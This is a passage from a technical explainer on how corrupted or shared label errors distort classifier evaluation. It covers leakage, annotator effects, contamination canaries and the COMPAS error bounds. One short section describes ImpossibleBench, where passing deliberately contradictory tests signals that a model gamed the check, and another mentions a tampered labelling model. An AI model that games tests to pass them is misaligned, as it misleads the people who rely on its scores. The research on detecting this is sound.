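The team should keep the original label column read-only and store the changes in a separate layer, with one row per change giving the message's identifier, the new label, the rule that produced it, the date and the person responsible. The training program applies this layer when it loads the data, and the test program never reads it. Saving only the script and its random seed is riskier, because a different row order or software version can produce different flips.

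The "original" label may be the majority vote of annotators who disagreed. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) argues for keeping each annotator's label, partly because researchers can use the disagreements in training and evaluation. If the dataset kept the separate votes on "I'll kill you if you're late again", a later reader could tell whether a change to "harmful" overruled one annotator or all of them.

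Changed labels can also reach the test data when someone shares a data set without recording the changes. Suppose a company relabels borderline messages to make its filter more cautious, then gives the file to a university. Even if the researchers there split the data first and never overwrite a label, they will still test on changed labels because they never received the originals.

Something similar has happened in research on predicting civil wars, although there the input data was altered rather than the labels. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked 12 papers that shared their code and data. They found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models clearly outperform logistic regression. Two of these had reused a data set in which someone had already filled in missing values. In one of the two, the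 complex model's lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 after correction.

In a third paper, Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) used the test labels to fill in missing values in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the error in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of their study. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which Muchlinski and colleagues did not report. The program that filled them in learned from the training data how each variable relates to civil war, then used the test labels to choose plausible values. A test case labelled "war" therefore received values typical of wars in the training data, and the model could infer the label from them. Two published critiques missed the error, and it remained in the revised code.

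The safeguard is to send the log of label changes along with the data. Kapoor and Narayanan propose the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that requires researchers to argue that their test is sound. They found that the form would have exposed the errors in all four papers. But a researcher can fill it in wrongly, and nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

### How common such faults are

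Kapoor and Narayanan call these faults data leakage, which they define as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They consider this a lower bound because most of the reviews they drew on had examined only the text of papers, not the code. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

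Of their eight types of leakage, preparing the training and test data together is the closest to relabelling before a split. Ten of the 41 sources on the running list report it. How closely the two match depends on the rule for changing labels. If a developer relabels every message containing the word "kill" as harmful, the file contains a link between word and label that does not exist outside it. A classifier that learns this link is marked correct for following it in the test, which is leakage by their definition. Random flips create no such link. They make test labels wrong in a way the classifier cannot learn to predict, so they can lower a score as well as raise it.

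Another type of leakage, dependence between training and test examples, includes images from one patient appearing in both sets. This type fits less well when the same people label both sets, because the labels then depend on each other but the examples may not. Kapoor and Narayanan treat a recorded outcome that poorly represents what researchers want to predict as a data quality problem instead of leakage. Their totals therefore show that researchers often fail to keep training and test data apart, but not how often changed labels end up in the test data.

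### Labelling both sets in the same way

Training and test labels can share a distortion even if nobody changes a label after it is assigned. If the same annotators label both sets and mark doubtful messages as harmful, the classifier learns to do the same and the test counts its answers as correct. The scores then mislead anyone who doesn't know about the rule. A model that labels both sets can have the same effect. If someone has tampered with it so that it labels investment scams harmless, a classifier that lets every investment scam through will get a perfect score on them.

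Because splitting the data early does not protect the test set here, the team needs other people, or at least a different model, to label it without seeing the existing labels. These labelers must use the definition that readers of the score have in mind.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured how much a model's test accuracy improves when the annotators who wrote the test examples also wrote training examples. They used three language datasets written mostly by a few annotators. In five trials on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they tested a model on questions from annotators who had written none of the training set. Its average accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random splits of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower in about half of the trials.

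To check whether those workers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each worker's examples into the training set. If the examples were just hard, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and one other collection, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been learning the worker's habits. But these workers wrote the questions as well as the answers, and people who only choose labels probably leave a weaker pattern for a model to learn. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets.

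In more than half of the 60 medical papers that Wei and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained on noisy labels but tested on labels of verified quality. In at least four, they trained and tested on the same data set, so the test labels were no more trustworthy than the training labels.

### Scoring one model on several sets of labels

Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, proposes scoring models on labels from more than one source. "Evaluation sovereignty" is Vasquez's term for how independent a score is of the process that produced the labels. The main test used records from the US Department of Energy's archive of scientific reports, which carry subject labels from routine indexing. Vasquez trained models on these labels, then tested them on more labels of the same kind and on 1,000 records that Vasquez had checked by hand. For comparison, Vasquez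 trained and tested other models on the curated subject headings of biomedical articles.

The table shows the best reported F1 scores, except for the first detailed-keyword score, which is a baseline. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, here pooled over all labels.

| Training labels | Test labels | Broad subjects | Detailed keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine indexing | Routine indexing | 0.64 | 0.54 |
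| Routine indexing | Checked by hand | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Curated headings | Curated headings | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The fall from 0.64 to 0.37 is the more reliable result. Those two scores come from different kinds of model, but the score also fell, from 0.61 to 0.37, when only simple word-frequency models were compared. The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 is harder to interpret because the scoring changed along with the labels. The test that gave 0.54 was restricted to a shortlist of 100 candidate labels, and the test that gave 0.03 had no such limit. Vasquez argues that the labels account for most of this fall, but did not run the comparison that would separate their effect from that of the scoring.

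Independent labels can also be wrong. One person checked all 1,000 records, and nobody measured whether a second reviewer would have agreed. The drop shows that Vasquez's labels differ a great deal from routine indexing, which the usual test on routine labels could not have revealed. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from indexing errors. The training and test labels for the biomedical articles also share a source, so the high scores there would not reveal a mistake that the curators made consistently.

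Vasquez also describes, but did not test, training a model on verified labels and testing it on routine ones. The model should look worse than it is, because distinctions that the routine labels lack would count as errors. A classifier trained on original labels would be at the same disadvantage if tested on changed ones.

### Correcting the test labels with a model

Teams that suspect errors in their test labels sometimes use a classifier to flag labels that differ from its predictions. This backfires if the classifier learned from changed labels. For example, a classifier that has learned to treat borderline messages as harmful will flag borderline test messages labeled "harmless". Each of these labels that the team then changes to "harmful" turns one of the classifier's false alarms into a correct answer.

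A safer procedure uses a model trained only on the original labels to select test labels for review, and has people choose the correct label without seeing the model's answer. The reviewers also check a random sample of the labels that the model did not flag. Otherwise they would correct only labels that differ from the model's answers, which tends to raise the model's score even when every correction is right.

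Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, measured what happens when one method corrects both the training and the test labels. They took nine standard data sets, assumed that the labels were right, and then changed some of them to favour one group. In one version, they gave members of that group the positive label with a set probability. In the other, they also gave everyone else the negative label with the same probability. They applied six correction methods to the altered labels, trained logistic regression models on the results, and scored the models on three versions of the test labels, each of which answers a different question:

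- **Altered labels** show how well a model predicts decisions that people are still making in a biased way.
- **Original labels** show how well a model trained on biased records would do once the bias had ended.
- **Corrected labels** are for the case in which even the original labels were biased, so that nobody has clean ones and the researchers have to estimate them.

A fairer model can score lower on the altered labels, as it can on the biased decisions that Kamiran and Calders scored against, so readers need to know which labels a score refers to.

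Three of the six methods gave the models a higher AUC on the corrected test labels than on the original labels. One of the three, "polishing", replaces each label with the most common prediction from several models trained on different samples of the data. If polishing produces both the training and the test labels, the final model can learn the same mistakes that are in the test labels, which probably explains the inflated score. One other method slightly understated the AUC, and only one came close to the correct figure under both kinds of bias. The measured gap between the groups was more reliable, although the three methods that inflated AUC also slightly understated this gap at the higher noise rates.

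Oliveira e Silva and colleagues could detect the inflation only because they had kept the original labels. Their experiment is limited because they chose the favoured group arbitrarily, often in data sets unrelated to discrimination, and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. A team without clean labels can still avoid using the method it is evaluating to correct the test set, and can also report results on the uncorrected labels.

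### Changing test labels to protect a test

Organisers of public tests sometimes plant wrong answers to detect models that were trained on the test set. Anyone can download a public test set, and a model trained on it, even by accident, can repeat the answers without being able to solve the problems. A model that wasn't trained on the test set could match the planted answers only by chance.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with ten options each, and the organiser replaces the published answers to 100 of them with options drawn at random. A model that answers every question correctly, without exposure to the published answers, will match the 900 unchanged answers and, on average, ten of the random ones. Its expected score is therefore 91%, the highest possible for any model without that exposure. The chance that it matches at least 25 of the random answers, and so scores 92.5% or more,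 is less than one in 50,000. A model that scores 98% has almost certainly been exposed to the published answers.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, use a variant of this idea that can also catch weaker models, whose total score would never reach the cap. They add one of several stock phrases to some of the questions. For each phrase, they draw one option at random and publish it as the answer to every question containing that phrase. A model trained on the test set learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears. To check a model, the organiser finds its most frequent answer for each phrase and counts how many match the planted options.

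An honest model may have habits, such as choosing the first option when unsure, but the random draw makes them irrelevant. With K options, each phrase matches with probability 1/K, independently of the others. The chance of at least m matches among B phrases is

Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)^i · (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), summed from i = m to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With a single phrase and ten options, the organiser would wrongly accuse one honest model in ten. With eight phrases, an honest model matches seven or more about once in 1.4 million cases.

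Cheng and colleagues trained five language models on altered versions of two multiple-choice tests. With eight phrases, every model trained this way matched at least seven, and no other model matched more than one. On a collection of open-ended tasks, one trained model matched only four of eight, which a model that hadn't trained on the test would do about once in 200 cases. The formula limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee detection, because a model may train on the test set without picking up the planted answers. The organiser also has to plant them before publishing the test.

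*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters programming tasks so that the automatic check accepts only a result that contradicts the written instructions, for example 3 where the correct count is 2. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so an honest model scores zero and a pass suggests that the model exploited the check. To check the altered tasks in one of their two collections, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solutions and discarded any task that these still passed. This and a similar check on unmodified code removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed result.

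*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends treating a pass on such an item as a reason to investigate, not as automatic proof of intentional cheating. It also recommends reporting these items separately from ordinary accuracy. If the organiser in the example above left the 100 random answers in the main score, a model that answered every question correctly would lose about nine points.

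## How far can corrupted test labels distort the measured error rates?

The message classifier from the earlier example catches 900 of 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags 450 of 9,000 harmless ones. Suppose 450 of the harmless test messages are mislabeled "harmful". The classifier's answers stay the same, so any change in its test scores comes from the labels.

### Two ways to change 450 labels

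If the changes fall at random, they affect 5% of the harmless messages. On average, the classifier had wrongly flagged 22.5 of these, which the developer now counts as catches. It had correctly let through the other 427.5, which the developer now counts as misses.

| Random changes | Answer: harmful | Answer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 922.5 | 527.5 | 1,450 |
| Labelled harmless | 427.5 | 8,122.5 | 8,550 |

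Suppose the 450 changed labels belong to exactly the messages that the classifier wrongly flags. This could happen if someone relabelled the whole pool by a rule before splitting it into training and test sets, and the classifier learned the rule.

| Changes that match the false alarms | Answer: harmful | Answer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 1,350 | 100 | 1,450 |
| Labelled harmless | 0 | 8,550 | 8,550 |

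The same classifier therefore gets three different reports:

| | Original labels | Random changes | Matching changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 63.6% | 93.1% |
| FPR | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 68.3% | 100% |

Random changes to the test labels make the classifier appear to miss more than a third of the harmful messages, when it actually misses a tenth. With matching changes, it appears to raise no false alarms, even though a third of the messages it flags are harmless.

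Recall falls so far under random changes because harmful messages are rare. The 450 relabelled messages are only 5% of the harmless ones, but they make up 31% of all messages labelled "harmful". That 31% is the contamination share α, and

measured recall = (1 − α) × true recall + α × (share of the relabelled messages that the classifier flags)

Measured recall here is 0.69 × 90% + 0.31 × 5%, or 63.6%. If only 1% of the messages were harmful, randomly relabelling 5% of the harmless ones as harmful would lower measured recall to 19%. If half were harmful, the same rate of relabelling would lower it to 86%. In the original example, randomly relabelling 90 harmless messages, less than 1% of the test set, would lower measured recall from 90% to 83%.

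### Which way the scores move

With two classes, each changed label turns a correct answer into a mistake or a mistake into a correct answer. Let f be the share of test labels that someone changed, and q the share of those changes that fall on the classifier's mistakes. Then

measured accuracy = true accuracy + f × (2q − 1)

The classifier looks less accurate than it is when fewer than half of the label changes fall on its mistakes, and more accurate when more than half do. Random changes make almost any useful classifier look worse, because most of them fall on examples it gets right. In the example, where f is 4.5%, random changes have a q of 5% and lower the measured accuracy by about four points, while matching changes have a q of 100% and raise it by 4.5 points.

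Other measures start to improve at different values of q. When harmless messages are relabeled "harmful", measured recall rises only if q is above the true recall of 90%, but measured FPR falls as soon as q is above the true FPR of 5%. Between those values, FPR looks better and recall looks worse. Precision cannot fall, because these changes can turn false alarms into catches but never the reverse. If half of the 450 changes fell on the classifier's false alarms, measured recall would be 77.6%, FPR 2.6% and precision 83.3%, but a developer who checked only accuracy would see no change from 94.5%.

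In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) used simulations to show that errors in test labels can make a classifier look either worse or better than it is. In one simulation, 100 of 1,000 cases were positive, the classifier classified 80% of each class correctly, and 10% of the test labels in each class were wrong. When the label errors were independent of the classifier's errors, its accuracy appeared to be 74% and its recall 50%. When every wrong label was on a case the classifier also got wrong, its accuracy appeared to be 90%, its recall 94% and its precision 65%, although its true precision was 31%.

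Shared errors can make even a useless classifier look good. Foody also simulated a classifier that was right half the time and tested it against labels that were wrong in 30% of cases, always where the classifier was wrong too. By the formula above, its measured accuracy is 80%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score that is zero for a coin toss, reached 0.65.

These simulations cover cases where the classifier's errors and the label errors overlap only by chance or overlap completely. With partial overlap, whether a measured rate is too high or too low can depend on how common the positive class is. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues considered a medical test and a reference standard that each have a recall of 80% and an FPR of 20%, with moderately related errors. In their example, measured recall is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common.

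For example, suppose the test flags 85% of the sick people whom the reference correctly labels sick, and 40% of the healthy people whom it wrongly labels sick. If 10% of people are sick, most of those labeled sick are really healthy, and measured recall is about 54%. If 90% are sick, nearly all of the "sick" labels are correct, and measured recall is about 84%. The test's errors overlap with the reference's to the same degree in both populations.

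### Real labels that hide good answers

Dental imaging gives a clear example of test labels that make a system look worse. A periapical lesion is an area of damaged bone around the tip of a tooth's root. Ordinary X-rays miss many lesions that cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan, detects. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions* compared an AI system's answers for 177 teeth with both kinds of image. CBCT showed 101 lesions. Ordinary X-rays showed 65 of these and no others, so using ordinary X-rays as the test labels has the same effect as relabelling 36 positives as negative.

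| | Scored against CBCT | Scored against conventional X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5 | 32 |
| Misses | 16 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 88.1% | 78.0% |
| Recall | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| FPR | 6.6% | 28.6% |

The system found 27 of the 36 lesions that the X-rays missed. Scored against the X-ray labels, these 27 correct answers count as false alarms, so the FPR more than quadruples. The system missed the other nine lesions, and those mistakes now count as correct. A quarter of the changed labels therefore fall on the system's mistakes, and the formula gives exactly the ten-point fall in accuracy.

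Measured recall rises even though the system looks worse overall, because the X-ray labels leave harder cases out of the positive class. The AI system found 75% of the lesions that the X-rays missed, compared with 89% of those visible on the X-rays. The comparison treats the CBCT labels as correct, but they contain errors too.

The evidence from protein research is weaker. Biologists know many pairs of proteins that interact, but they have no reliable list of pairs that don't. Researchers who train a classifier to predict interactions usually use random pairs as negatives, and a few of these pairs do interact, though nobody has discovered it yet. If the classifier correctly identifies one of them, its prediction counts as a false positive.

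Wang and Ganapathiraju (2015), in *Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets*, measured this distortion using yeast proteins, whose interactions are relatively well known. They treated only the 5,008 interactions among a random fifth of the proteins as known, and drew negatives from all the remaining pairs. They trained a random forest on these labels, then scored it before and after correcting the test labels. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is higher for better classifiers.

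| Share of test pairs labelled as interacting | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| 10% | 0.279 | 0.284 |

These differences are small, which fits Wang and Ganapathiraju's conclusion that treating random pairs as negative does not affect the evaluation very much. They also write that testing with the wrong labels "grossly" underestimates the classifier's ability, but the figures support this less well.

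Even the small improvement may have little to do with the classifier. Correcting the labels adds positives to the test set, and this measure rises with the share of positives, even for a classifier that ranks pairs at random. About one in 230 yeast pairs interacts, so correction should raise the share of positives by roughly 0.4 percentage points. For random ranking, that alone would add about 0.004 to the score, which is most of the increase in both rows.

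In a second experiment with artificial data, Wang and Ganapathiraju hid 80% of the positives and found much larger gaps. With 10% of the test examples labelled positive, the score was 0.202 with hidden positives and 0.308 with complete labels. But the hidden positives also affected the training data, so part of this gap may come from a worse classifier.

### Real labels that share the model's mistakes

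Some test labels in dental AI also make a system look more accurate than it is. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation at the root tip. In 33 of them, the test labels came from a person reading the same image that the system received. If a lesion exists but doesn't show in the image, the person and the system both miss it, and the researchers count the system's answer as correct.

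Alkhattab and Bokhary compare two evaluations of one commercial platform family. The platform's recall was 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same X-rays. Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025), in *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, tested it against CBCT scans instead and found a recall of 47.9%. The gap can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the evaluations also covered different patients. The first included only 60 teeth and the second 339. Alkhattab and Bokhary therefore offer the comparison as an illustration, not as a measurement of the labels' effect.

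They also calculate what a high score could conceal if a system simply reproduced the human labels. In one study of human cadavers, people reading a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. Suppose an AI system flags 90% of the lesions that the reader finds and 2% of those that the reader misses. Its recall for all lesions is then

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26

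The researchers would report 90%. The true figure would be higher if the system could detect lesions that people overlook, as the system tested on 177 teeth did. The researchers could not tell whether it does from labels based on the same image the system analyzed.

When a test and its reference share mistakes, measured recall can be higher than true recall even as the measured false positive rate (FPR) looks worse than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test detects only half of typhoid cases and produces no false positives. The test under study has a true recall of 80%. If it tends to miss the same patients as the reference, with a correlation of 0.4, its measured recall rises to 96%. Its measured FPR is 16%, compared with the 10% true FPR implied by the figures, because it still detects 64% of the patients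 the reference misses, and these count as false positives.

Larger image classifiers may be more prone to this kind of overlap. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that they reproduce systematic label errors in their predictions more than smaller models do.

### Bounds on the true rates when some positives are hidden

In most of these examples, someone had better labels to compare with. Often there are none, but researchers can still calculate how far the true error rates could lie from the measured ones. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Researchers cannot observe every crime, so they usually test these tools on whether the police arrested the person again. Someone who reoffends without being caught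 gets the label "did not reoffend".

These labels are biased because an arrest depends on policing as well as on what the person did, not because anyone altered them on purpose. Fogliato and colleagues cite drug crime, where surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, but black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The calculation would be the same if someone had deliberately relabelled some reoffenders as non-reoffenders in a correct list, since it depends only on how many reoffenders are mislabelled and how the tool classified them.

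Let h be the share of all defendants who reoffended without a new arrest, and let H be their number. Assume that everyone who was arrested again had really reoffended. Correcting the labels would then move H people from the negative class to the positive class. The only unknown is how many of them the tool had rated as high risk:

- If it rated all of them high risk, they were all counted as false positives and are really true positives.
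- If it rated none of them high risk, they were all counted as true negatives and are really false negatives.

With TP, FP, TN and FN as the measured counts, these two extremes give the bounds

(FP − H) / (FP + TN − H) ≤ true FPR ≤ FP / (FP + TN − H)

FN / (TP + FN + H) ≤ true FNR ≤ (FN + H) / (TP + FN + H)

They hold as long as H is no larger than FP or TN.

Fogliato and colleagues apply the bounds to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. The counts come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It counted medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among 2,454 white defendants, there were 505 true positives, 349 false positives, 1,139 true negatives and 461 false negatives. The measured FPR was therefore 23%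 and the measured FNR was 48%.

At h = 12%, about 294 of these white defendants reoffended without a new arrest. That is 12% of all white defendants, but 23% of those who reoffended. Fogliato and colleagues chose 12% because it raises the white reoffending rate from 39% to 51%, the rate of new arrests among black defendants. The table applies their bounds to ProPublica's counts and adds their bounds for the AUC.

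| Hidden share h | True FPR | True FNR | True precision | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 16.6–25.6% | 42.3–53.6% | 59.1–73.5% | 0.63–0.76 |
| 12% | 4.6–29.2% | 36.6–59.9% | 59.1–93.6% | 0.51–0.84 |

At 12%, the data are consistent with the tool wrongly rating anywhere from almost no white defendants to nearly three in ten as high risk. Its AUC could be anywhere from close to that of random guessing to fairly good.

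If COMPAS rated all the hidden reoffenders as high risk, its true FPR and FNR are both lower than measured, at 4.6% and 36.6%. If it rated none of them as high risk, both are higher than measured, at 29.2% and 59.9%. Neither extreme is likely. When Fogliato and colleagues simulated several ways in which the chance of arrest might vary with risk, the hidden reoffenders were usually spread across high and low scores. If COMPAS rated the same share of hidden reoffenders as high risk as it did of arrested ones, the true FNR would equal the measured 48%, and the true FPR would be about 16%.

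The bounds also bear on ProPublica's disputed conclusion that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes for black and white defendants. ProPublica found an FPR of 45% and an FNR of 28% for black defendants. Both lie outside the ranges for white defendants at h = 12%, so that much hidden reoffending could not remove either gap, regardless of how COMPAS had classified the hidden reoffenders.

Hidden reoffending among white defendants could not narrow both gaps between black and white defendants at once. The true false positive rate for white defendants is above the measured one only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk. Their true false negative rate is below the measured one only if it rated more than 52% of them as high risk. Between those figures, both gaps are wider than ProPublica measured. These results assume that the labels of black defendants are correct.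 Fogliato and colleagues call this assumption implausible but use it to simplify the main analysis. Allowing for hidden reoffending among black defendants would turn their error rates into ranges too.

Conclusions that depend on passing a statistical test can be much more fragile. COMPAS appeared to be calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of new arrests. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS would fail their calibration test if there were 20 hidden reoffenders, all of them white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10. When they limited how many hidden reoffenders could share a score, it took 30.

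*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found another fault in ProPublica's data, separate from the problem of hidden crimes. ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders who entered the data too late for a full two years of follow-up, but dropped non-reoffenders who entered equally late. Removing these reoffenders lowers the white reoffending rate from 39% to 30% and the precision for white defendants from 59% to 49%. The FPR does not change, and the FNR rises only from 47.7% to 48.8%, because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others. On the corrected data, a hidden share of 12% would put the true FPR for white defendants between about 8% and 28%, and the true FNR between about 35% and 63%.

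## Can corrupted labels still pick the right model and the right threshold?

Developers use held-out labels to measure how often a classifier is wrong, and also to choose among classifiers or thresholds. They can choose correctly even when the measurements are wrong, as long as the best option still scores highest. For example, if wrong labels lowered every classifier's measured accuracy by ten points, the best classifier would still come first. How much real label errors affect the choice depends on which examples are mislabeled and which measure the developer uses to compare the options.

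### Balanced error and AUC keep their order

Suppose the label changes are random within each class. With α as the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and β as the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong, the earlier formula for measured recall and its counterpart for false alarms become:

measured FNR = (1 − α)·FNR + α·(1 − FPR)

measured FPR = (1 − β)·FPR + β·(1 − FNR)

The average of the two lines is the relation that Menon and colleagues prove:

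measured balanced error = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β)/2

The multiplier and the constant are the same for every classifier, so the order of the classifiers stays the same as long as α + β is below 1. In the running example with 450 random changes, α is 0.310 and β is 0. The classifier's measured balanced error rises from 7.5% to 20.7%. The rival, which misses 500 harmful messages and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones, goes from 25.3% to 33.0%. Both measurements are far too high, but the first classifier still has the lower error. Its lead shrinks from 17.8 points to 12.3, so chance is more likely to reverse the order on a small test set.

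The AUC follows the same formula. With these labels, a true AUC of 0.95 would measure 0.81 and one of 0.90 would measure 0.78.

Other measures generally lack this property because the measured FNR depends partly on the true FPR, so a classifier can lower its measured FNR by raising more false alarms. When the two rates have equal weight, the unwanted terms combine so that both true rates are scaled by the same factor. Menon and colleagues prove that no other weighting of the two rates works for every α and β. Other measures can still work for particular kinds of noise. If both classes have the same flip rate, accuracy also ranks classifiers in the same order as it would with clean labels. If the only errors are positives randomly mislabeled as negatives, recall is unaffected and precision falls by the same proportion for every classifier.

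When one class's labels are flipped more often than the other's, accuracy on the corrupted labels can rank the less accurate classifier first. Suppose another classifier misses 500 harmful messages and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones. On the original labels, its accuracy is 94.6%, compared with 94.5% for the first classifier. After the 450 random label changes, its accuracy falls to 90.1%, while the first classifier's falls to 90.5%.

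The earlier formula for measured accuracy shows how large such shifts can be. If a share f of the labels is wrong, and shares q₁ and q₂ of those wrong labels fall on the mistakes of two classifiers, then in a two-class test

measured gap = true gap + 2f × (q₁ − q₂)

Here f is 4.5% and the two shares are 5% and 0.4%, so the gap changes by 0.4 points. When wrong labels are rare and the classifiers make similar mistakes, only classifiers with nearly equal scores can swap ranks.

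### Choosing with a noisy validation set

A guarantee for accuracy itself, with any number of classes, comes from *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. It has three conditions:

- The noise is class-conditional.
- In every class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.
- The candidates include a perfect classifier.

The perfect classifier then has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels, and any classifier that scores close to it is nearly perfect:

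true error ≤ (highest possible noisy accuracy − this classifier's noisy accuracy) / m

The margin m is the smallest difference, across classes, between the probability of the correct label and that of the most common wrong label. If a developer relabels 30% of the harmless messages, m is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A classifier that scores two percentage points below the maximum on the corrupted labels then has a true error of at most 0.02 / 0.4 = 5%.

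The theorem doesn't cover comparisons between two imperfect classifiers. The noise that reversed the ranking of the 94.6% and 94.5% classifiers meets the first two conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover ambiguous inputs, for which no classifier can be perfect. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) covers them by assuming class-preserving noise, which leaves the most likely label for each input unchanged. The best achievable classifier then still ranks first. The noise violates this condition for the earlier message with a 55% chance of being about logins, because it made "passwords" the most likely label.

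A finite validation set adds chance error. With 1,000 noisy examples, the validation score of a classifier fixed in advance exceeds its expected noisy accuracy by at most 4.8 points with 99% probability. For the best of 20 classifiers, the limit is 6.2 points. Comparisons between classifiers are usually more precise than these limits suggest, because all the candidates are scored on the same examples.

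Noisy validation also worked well in the paper's experiments. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a network trained to the end reached 74.2% accuracy on clean test labels. Choosing the stopping point with 5,000 noisy validation labels raised this to 90.1%. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing images with naturally occurring label errors, accuracy was 69.0% with clean validation labels and 69.1% with noisy ones. But in the earlier bowel-tissue experiment, Co-Teaching did about five points worse when the stopping point was chosen with noisy labels.

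### What audits of test sets have found

Real labelling mistakes often fall on particular kinds of example, so these guarantees may not apply. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten test sets, with individual rates from 0.15% to about 10%. An algorithm called confident learning flagged suspicious labels, which crowd workers then reviewed. Correcting the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged.

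On the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 34 models. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. These images made up only 2.9% of the test set, so they barely affected the overall ranking. The researchers then raised that share by removing correctly labelled images at random. When it reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Larger models still tended to lead on the original labels, so a developer who had only those would probably have chosen the worse model.

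Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers found the errors. They used a ResNet-50 to flag the images and propose new labels, which could favour similar networks. But that would not explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50.

A newer audit avoids this problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. The top two of the ten models they tested kept their places, but SigLIP2-g replaced EffNetV2 in third and DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh.

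The overall leader, EVA-02, was right on 36% of the single-class images with a wrong original label. GPT-5.4, eighth overall, was right on 46%. So models that match the original labels well can again be worse where those labels are wrong. However, the annotators saw suggestions from other models, which may have favoured models similar to those. The new scoring also accepts any object present in the image, so some of the changes in rank come from this leniency.

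Even a very high rate of label errors can leave a ranking of models mostly unchanged. ImageNet-Hard contains many label errors because it consists of images that an earlier model got wrong, and a correct prediction is marked wrong when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that for 32% of the benchmark's ImageNet images, none of the accepted answers is correct. Guo rescored 103 models on these images, accepting only classes that people had found in each one. More than 96% of model pairs kept their order, and no top-ten model moved by more than two places.

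Rankings of systems that turn questions into database queries look much less stable. The reference query serves as the label in these tests, although the task is not classification. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one such test, BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 62.8% of those they could check in another. They then corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples and reran 16 systems. Some systems moved by as many as nine places, and CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the orders before and after correction was only 0.32, where 1 would mean they were identical.

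Some of that movement may have other causes. With 100 examples, each score has a margin of error of nearly ten points. The corrections also changed some questions, not just reference queries, so the systems took a partly different test. But the problem remains after a clean-up of BIRD in November 2025. *SALUS* (2026), which presents an automated auditing tool, estimates that about 37% of the updated examples still contain errors and that systems within 5.09 points of each other cannot be ranked.

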